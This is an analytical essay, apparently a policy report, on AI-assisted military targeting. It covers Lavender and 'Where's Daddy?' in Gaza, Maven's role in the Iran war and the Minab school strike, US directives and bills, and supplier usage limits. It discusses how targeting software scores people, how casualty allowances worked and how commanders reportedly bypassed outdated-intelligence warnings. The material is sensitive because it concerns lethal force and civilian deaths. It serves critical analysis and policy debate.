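Most public knowledge of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. The officers said Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents for the same features, and scored each person from 1 to 100. Commanders set the score at which a person became a target. Lowering it produced more targets, but Lavender also marked more people by mistake, such as police officers, civil defence workers and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

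According to the officers, the list reached 37,000 people. The army checked several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers adopt the lists with little further checking. A reviewer typically spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone it listed.

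A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have left, a house that had ten residents before the war was counted as having five, even if the whole family had stayed and taken in relatives.

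The Gospel recommends buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's target-generating machine had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, up from about 50 a year before that.

The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said analysts examine each target independently and officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

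This dispute is partly about words, because a database that scores people can serve as a target list if officers treat it as one. The officers' claim about how their colleagues used it is harder to check. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if a human had made the decision, but those reports probably originate with the same six officers. The casualty allowance has better support. In December 2024, a separate New York Times investigation described an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack that let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its methods remained lawful.

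Human Rights Watch analysed four Israeli digital tools and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Three of them are Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". The fourth tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people remain in each part of Gaza after an evacuation order. Phone signals give only a rough location, and a phone with no power gives none, so a district can look empty when many people are still there. Human Rights Watch worked from official statements, press reports, interviews and some data the military had put online, and did not inspect the software. Its analysis is good evidence that the tools can mislead officers, but it does not establish how many people died as a result.

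If the officers' account is right, the system took civilians into account mainly through a cap on how many could be killed. The objective was to kill listed men, and the software was judged by whether its names were correct. The officers say "Where's Daddy?" detected when a man came home, so it could presumably also detect when he left. A person-first designer could have used the same tracking data to tell officers when he was away from his family.

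### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts handle the large volume of drone images. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!. Maven has been used in targeting since at least 2019, when American forces used it in the operation that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

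In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures measure how well an early version recognised objects in pictures. Today's Maven Smart System does much more than recognise objects.

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Maven was used in Iran. As the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* recounts, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed how the unit should attack and with what weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does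 not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. They averaged one target every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each target, but nobody has published how many teams there were or how long they took. Planners may also have listed many of the targets long before the war.

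The other figure comes from a sworn statement that the Pentagon's chief AI officer made in June 2026 for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, contributed to work in Maven that deployed "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The statement does not establish how much Grok contributed. The two figures also do not show that the pace fell after the first day, because the first is the number of targets selected and the second is the number attacked.

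### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat identified a Tomahawk cruise missile from video and satellite images. A UN fact-finding mission later reported that two cruise missiles had hit the school.

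The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), American senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. They wrote that this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Reuters investigation cited in Air Force Times found that the school had its own website and was active on social media by the time of the strike. American military records still listed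 the site as part of the base.

The people choosing targets had several chances to notice that the building was a school. An analyst had recorded this, but The Decoder reports that nobody saw the note because the relevant systems were not linked. Recent satellite photographs showed the wall and a separate entrance, though someone would have had to compare them with older ones. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which concentrated on missiles and countries such as China, so a record of a naval site was more likely to be old.

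The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reported this for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

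No published investigation has attributed the strike to an AI error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people working from old information. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes a later Bloomberg report that gave software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day and some officers trusted those recommendations too much. They also said civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, never assessed the site.

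The two accounts are compatible. If Maven used a record that listed the site as a military base and recommended it as one, it processed the record correctly, and the result was still wrong. The early test on tanks is therefore a poor guide to what happened in Minab, because the result could be wrong without the software misreading an image. But an old record may look more trustworthy when it appears on a new list beside a recommended weapon, and an officer with only minutes to decide has little reason to ask how old it is.

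The inquiry has moved slowly. By 11 March it had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, possibly because of outdated data. Lawfare describes it as a formal fact-finding inquiry led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. The general reportedly submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further study. Cohen's other sources complained that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

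In July President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing and the Pentagon would publish the results when the time came. Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Outside bodies have reached legal conclusions without the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The first conclusion is easier to support with the known facts, because the school was visible to anyone who looked. Whether the strike was a war crime depends partly on what the people responsible knew or intended, and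 the unpublished interviews are probably the best evidence of that.

### What the armies counted

| Measure | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 20 seconds to review a name (officers' account) | Strike planning in minutes, not hours or days |
| Volume | 37,000 people listed (officers' account) | Over 1,000 targets selected in 24 hours, and 2,000 attacked in 96 hours |
| Accuracy | About 90% of sampled names correct (officers' account) | No wartime figure published |
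| Civilians | Deaths allowed per strike (officers' account) | No figure published for civilians spared |

Neither army has published an estimate of how many civilians its software saved. This doesn't prove that neither cared about sparing civilians. American planners normally estimate civilian casualties before a strike and keep the estimates secret, and they may have done so in Iran. Officials describing an AI product to a court or a conference will also naturally mention its output. The published figures therefore show what impressed the two armies about the software, but only suggest what they told it to do.

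Decisions in which two aims conflicted are better evidence. Updating the records on Iran would have delayed the target list, and commanders reportedly chose not to wait. In Gaza, officers reportedly chose to bomb a house with a man and his family inside rather than wait for him to leave and risk losing the target.

The two choices imply different priorities. An army that valued all civilians equally and whose sole aim was to save lives would kill 20 bystanders to reach a junior militant only if his death saved more than 20 others. Few junior militants can have been that dangerous. The allowance of 20 therefore implies that the army either gave Palestinian lives much less weight than others or placed great value on destroying Hamas. Both fit a state-first specification. But 20 was the maximum, and many strikes may have killed far fewer.

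The strike in Minab did nothing for American security and brought condemnation from the United Nations, so a careful planner who put the state first would also have heeded the warnings. If the CNN report is right, the commanders put speed ahead of both the state's interests and the children's safety.

### The case that precision spares civilians

The best argument for AI in targeting is that armies kill civilians when they know too little about what they are striking. An army that knows exactly where a launcher is can use one small bomb instead of twenty large ones. If it also knows who lives next door, it can delay the strike. Guided weapons provide some historical support for this argument. In 1999 NATO aircraft flew more than 10,000 strike sorties over Yugoslavia, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths, far fewer than the bombing of cities caused in earlier wars. But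 the aims of bombing and many other things had also changed since those wars, and the 1999 campaign did not use modern AI.

Minab gives the argument some support. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check might well have found the school, which had its own website. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). No published measure shows whether these changes have prevented any mistakes.

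Human analysts don't set an especially high standard for software to beat. In Maven's early test, they still failed on 16% of the tanks, and people wrote, kept and trusted the record that called the school a base. Software doesn't get tired after 900 targets in a day, but it can repeat the same mistake on all of them.

Better information may not reduce total deaths. If software lets an army strike ten times as many targets, total deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by more than 90%. The extra strikes might also shorten the war or stop attacks on towns in the army's own country, so a full account would have to include any lives saved in these ways.

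Identifying targets more accurately also saves few civilians when the orders permit many bystander deaths. If a hundred strikes on homes each kill the listed man and 15 bystanders, and one listed man in ten is a civilian listed by mistake, the strikes kill 1,510 civilians. Improving the software until only one man in a hundred is listed by mistake lowers the total to 1,501. Keeping the worse software but allowing only five bystander deaths per strike lowers it to 510 at most. An army that bought AI to protect civilians would therefore have had good reason to lower the number of bystander deaths it allowed per strike, but Israel reportedly raised it.

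The case for AI is stronger when the software can only hold back a strike. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A tool that compares an approved target with a map and flags it for review would arguably not be the basis for the decision, so both sides could accept it. Someone would still need the time and authority to respond, because the databases on Iran already contained warnings and commanders went ahead anyway.

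### Separating software from orders

Several things changed at once in both wars. In Iran, Maven was working at a new scale while Hegseth was boasting of looser rules of engagement. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, the records were old, and commanders wanted a large first strike. In Gaza, the army used new software in a crowded territory just after it had raised its casualty allowances. Any of these could have caused a high death toll. The same orders might even have killed more people without the software.

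The effect of each cause also depends on the others. An outdated record might go through three checks: a comparison of photographs, a database warning and a review by specialists. If each check misses the error half the time, independently of the others, all three miss it one time in eight. Removing the specialists raises that risk to one in four, an increase of 12.5 percentage points. If commanders already bypass the warning, removing the specialists raises the risk from one in four to one in two, an increase of 25 percentage points. The effect of cutting staff or adding software therefore depends on which other checks are in use.

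Investigators could get much further with records that armies already keep or could easily keep.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the site appear on the list? | The database's edit history, and a log of what the software recommended and from which data |
| Did anyone see a warning? | A log of each warning, who dismissed it and what reason they gave |
| Did reviewers have time? | The minutes they spent on each target, and any deadline in their orders |
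| Had the orders changed? | Dated rules of engagement and casualty allowances |
| Were the right people there? | Duty rosters, and a list of targets that specialists assessed |
| How often did the checks work? | Targets rejected and strikes called off, with reasons |

As of early July, nobody had asked the DIA to review the Minab strike, although it normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented and thought the review could have run alongside the inquiry. An independent inquiry may be better at assigning fault, but a review by imagery specialists would probably have shown sooner which other records were out of date.

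Even complete logs would show only what happened, not how much the software affected it. To measure that, the Pentagon could give the first day's target list to analysts with the same intelligence and deadline but without Maven's recommendations, and count how many civilian sites each method missed. It could then repeat the exercise with Maven and a longer deadline. If analysts caught the school when they had more time but not when they worked without Maven, the deadline mattered more than the software.

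Israel's records might allow a comparison without an exercise. According to the New York Times investigation, the army began to tighten its casualty limits in November 2023 and presumably kept using the same tools. Comparing civilian deaths per strike on junior militants shortly before and after the change would give an estimate of the limits' effect. It would be rough because ground troops had entered Gaza about a week earlier and hundreds of thousands of people were moving south, which also changed who was at home when the bombs fell.

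## Whom current laws, contracts and test requirements name as protected

Armies keep the settings of their targeting software secret, but governments publish some of the rules its developers must follow. These rules partly show whom defence AI must protect and how anyone would check that it does.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and lawyers also review them.

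The directive covers bystanders under the term "non-targets". Before development, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, "consistent with commander and operator intent". They don't have to find that the risk is low. A lawful weapon could therefore pass this part of the review whether it suited a commander who would accept ten civilian deaths or one who would accept none.

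The definition of failure also depends on the commander's intentions. Developers must reduce "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". These engagements include attacks on people whom the commander did not mean to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense adds that developers need not reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never attacks, which is sensible, since no weapon could pass a zero-risk test. But the definition gives no weight to reducing deaths further once a weapon reaches an acceptable level. If versions C and D of the launcher system both reach that level, the definition gives no reason to prefer D, although D kills a third as many townspeople as C.

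The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None mentions civilians. "Equitable" means the Pentagon will try to minimise unintended bias, which could help a civilian if software tended to mistake men of his ethnic group for fighters.

The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon, such as a system like Maven when it only recommends targets. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment. This exemption covers only attacks on equipment, so it would not apply to a robot that fired on a frightened resident to protect itself. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

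The directive also does not bind the rest of the government. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control. It therefore offers little protection to a resident who fears her own state's security services. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's phrase about human judgement without clarifying it.

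### A strategy built on speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy in January to make its forces "more lethal and efficient" with AI. One of the strategy's seven leading projects develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The unclassified memo mentions no civilians except the department's own employees.

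Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". The memo does not define "mission impact", which could include sparing civilians.

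The Pentagon also wants suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a primary criterion for purchases. If a thorough test of how a model treats civilians takes six weeks, it will finish 12 days after soldiers start using the model. Test results for an earlier model may not apply to the new one, because Chupilkin found that two models from the same company could weigh soldiers' and civilians' deaths quite differently.

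A supporter of the strategy could say that rules on civilians don't belong in a memo about adopting software, because the law and the rules of engagement already supply them. That is partly right, but developers will still work hardest on what their customer measures. A supporter could also say that an army that adopts AI more slowly than China's may fail to protect anyone. That depends on the length of the delay, since waiting two more years for a model update might weaken deterrence but two more weeks would probably have little effect.

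The strategy could also weaken existing rules. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also tells officials to eliminate "blockers", including testing and certification. Defense One (2026) also counts "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. Congress could prevent this by putting the same requirements into law.

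### What the Senate bills would test

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming Chappell compare them in Just Security.

| Sponsor | A requirement that could protect civilians | A way to check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Officials sort systems by how much human judgement they need to limit risks to life | Testing throughout a system's life |
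| Gillibrand | Uncertain or unusual outputs go to a person for review | Audit records for the most consequential uses |
| Kelly | Commanders or operators understand the situation in which they use a weapon | Records of targeting decisions |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Testing with a realistic civilian presence |
| Slotkin | No lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement | A limit on error rates before anyone may waive the ban |

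Elissa Slotkin's error-rate test comes closest to setting a pass mark. The defence secretary could waive her proposed ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of a trained human operator doing similar work. The test would therefore apply only to weapons considered for a waiver, not to every AI system.

A single error rate can hide who suffers from the errors. Suppose trained operators and an autonomous drone each judge 1,000 cars, of which 900 belong to civilians and 100 to militants.

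| | Trained operators | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian cars marked for attack | 9 | 27 |
| Militants' cars missed | 31 | 8 |
| All errors | 40 | 35 |

The drone passes with an error rate of 3.5% against the operators' 4%, but it would attack three times as many civilian cars. Congress could fix this by requiring a separate comparison for each kind of error. Even then, a drone that matched the operators' rate but judged ten times as many cars would attack ten times as many civilians. An army could also make its software look better by rushing the operators it is compared with, since people with one minute per car will make more mistakes than people with ten.

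Adam Schiff's bill covers where systems are tested. An empty range has no civilian cars to attack, so the drone would look far better than the operators there, with eight errors compared with their 31. Testers would learn nothing about the 27 civilian cars. The bill would also require testers to examine how people and software work together, however the Pentagon buys the system.

Slotkin's bill sets a pass mark but doesn't specify who must be present during the test, while Schiff's bill specifies who must be present but sets no pass mark. They would work better combined into a rule that software tested among civilians must wrongly attack no more of them than trained people would. A state-first designer could readily accept this rule, because an army gains nothing from bombing the wrong car. The rule would not cover bystanders who die when the army hits the right car, and state-first and person-first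 designers are most likely to disagree about these deaths.

Wilbanks and Chappell ask whether a successful test should demonstrate technical performance, military effectiveness, legal compliance or civilian protection. The bills give little guidance on this, though the choice can determine which system an army buys, as in the launcher example. A minister told only that a system had "passed" would not know which of these the test had demonstrated.

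None of the bills systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before an AI system enters service, or provides for reviews of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian deaths. Wilbanks and Chappell think Congress could borrow from the Pentagon's existing civilian-harm policies, which still formally exist although most of the staff have gone.

### The defence bill in December 2026

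These proposals are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind the system's choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

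The draft bans AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also bans certain kinds of domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. It drops Slotkin's waiver. Her error-rate test would have applied only to waivers, so the test seems not to apply under the stricter ban.

Under one passage, officials would sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to the Pentagon's personnel or harm to civilians. The passage doesn't rank the two groups, so in the apartment building example, where shelling endangers residents and an assault endangers soldiers, both risks would count and the officials or the commander would still have to choose between them.

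The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The strike on the school in Minab might be left out, because Maven may have worked as designed but used an outdated record. A simple remedy would be to record every civilian death in a strike planned with the help of AI, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

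The House version has less detail on safeguards but would fill the largest gap in Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to extend the directive to software that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that many specialists check one another in ordinary planning, but that it is almost impossible to understand how AI reached a decision. Bill Bender, a retired air force general, also favours oversight but expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves. His worry would apply less to a limit on results, such as the number of civilians wrongly attacked, because better software would meet the limit without any change in the rule.

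Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House approved its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran. Only a Senate committee had approved the Senate text when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the House bill in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

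Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the final package could appear within days. Until then, the public cannot know which AI provisions survived the negotiations. If the negotiators drop them all, the main American rule will still be a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

### Who decides and who is protected

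Most of these texts rely on a human being to prevent harm, but putting a human in control does not settle whose safety that person should protect. Suppose two officers each consider when to strike the launcher in the foreign village. Both have an hour, good information and full power to stop the weapon. The first has orders to minimise deaths among the state's own people, so he strikes immediately, and about 12 villagers die. The second has orders to count everyone equally, so she strikes later, and about three die.

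Human control is still worth having because an officer may notice that a building is a school, and a court can punish an officer but not a program. Wilbanks and Chappell ask how much time, information and independence reviewers need for their approval to mean anything. More of each would reduce mistakes, which helps civilians under almost any priority, but it would not make the first officer give the villagers' lives more weight.

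Removing the human decision sometimes protects people better. A system that shoots down rockets over a town may have only seconds to act, and the rockets may land if it waits for approval. An interceptor that can fire only at rockets also puts few other people at risk. A designer who puts persons before states might therefore want less human control over air defence than over strikes on a town.

### Limits set by a supplier

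A company can also try to limit how a military uses its product. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had proposed for its contract. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as Just Security recounts.

Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance exclusion protects people in the United States from their own government but does not protect foreigners abroad. The weapons exclusion protects anyone near such a weapon, including foreign civilians and American soldiers. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for these weapons, so its objection might disappear as models improve.

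Neither of Anthropic's two exclusions covered software that advises a person who then approves a strike, so Claude's reported role in Iran, helping to identify points of interest, would have been compatible with both. The exclusions also did not address how many bystanders a strike might kill. They were much narrower than a person-first specification, and a supplier may struggle to check even narrow limits when its customer works on classified networks.

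In its strategy, the Department of War rules out such limits in principle and wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

There is a good democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an officer might find mid-operation that the software would not do something lawful and urgent, or a supplier might refuse to help defend a country whose politics it disliked. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might not want every supplier to have the same power.

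However, when a company declines to sell something, the government can buy it from someone else, as the Pentagon did, so the refusal does not overrule the government. Designating the company a supply chain risk goes further than changing supplier, because it can also discourage others from using the company's products. The democratic argument is also weaker where the people at risk are foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. They have no vote on a company's board either, so the content of the limits matters more to them than who sets them.

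Under "any lawful use", foreign civilians get whatever protection the law gives them, and in practice the government's own lawyers often decide what that law means. Wilbanks and Chappell write that American forces have killed more than 200 civilians in the Caribbean and the Pacific, outside any armed conflict, on suspicion of drug trafficking. They regard human rights law, which the Senate bills do not address, as the standard for such killings. A supplier that thought the attacks illegal could do little to withhold its software from them unless its contract let it act on its own reading of the law.

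The Senate committee's proposed bans on certain domestic surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement resemble Anthropic's two exclusions. If the bans become law, they will apply to every supplier, and elected representatives rather than a company will have set the limits.

### Rules beyond the United States

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that ranks targets for a strike. EU legislators reasoned that international law was a better framework for military AI and that each member state was responsible for its own national security.

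The exemption matters at home as well as in war. The Act applies when police use a camera network to look for a burglar, but not when a security service uses a system only for national security, even if the person on the screen is a peaceful dissident. Human rights law still protects her, but she would probably have to learn about the surveillance before she could challenge it.

Many governments have also endorsed international declarations on military AI. Human Rights Watch lists the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, and the outcome documents of the REAIM summits. It objects that their abstract language of "responsibility" could obscure states' existing duties under international law. The Political Declaration includes a call for governments to consider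 how AI could improve the protection of civilians, but it is not binding and sets no test. The criticism is fair, though rival armies might not have signed anything more precise.

Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions is more explicitly about civilians. It would last until states met several conditions, such as keeping the systems' speed and scale within what users can understand and not using data gathered in violation of human rights. Human Rights Watch also asks states to reaffirm that AI should not lower the standard of civilian protection. An army that already allowed 20 civilian deaths per strike could comply by continuing to allow 20, so a designer who puts persons first would have to require stronger protection.

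A moratorium might also stop an army from using software that spares civilians. If the army's only alternative to version D of the launcher system is an artillery barrage, the townspeople are better off with D. Human Rights Watch could reply that nobody has tested real systems well enough to know which ones are like D. That reply is convincing for now, since neither the United States nor Israel has published an estimate of the civilians its targeting software has saved.

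Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a UN group of governmental experts has worked on elements of an international instrument. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Rules for autonomous weapons would probably not cover software like Maven when it only recommends targets. Drafters must also choose between limits such as requiring a person to authorise every attack and banning autonomous weapons from inhabited areas. The ban would give residents some protection whoever is in command, whereas under the authorisation requirement their safety would depend on the orders given to the person authorising the attack.
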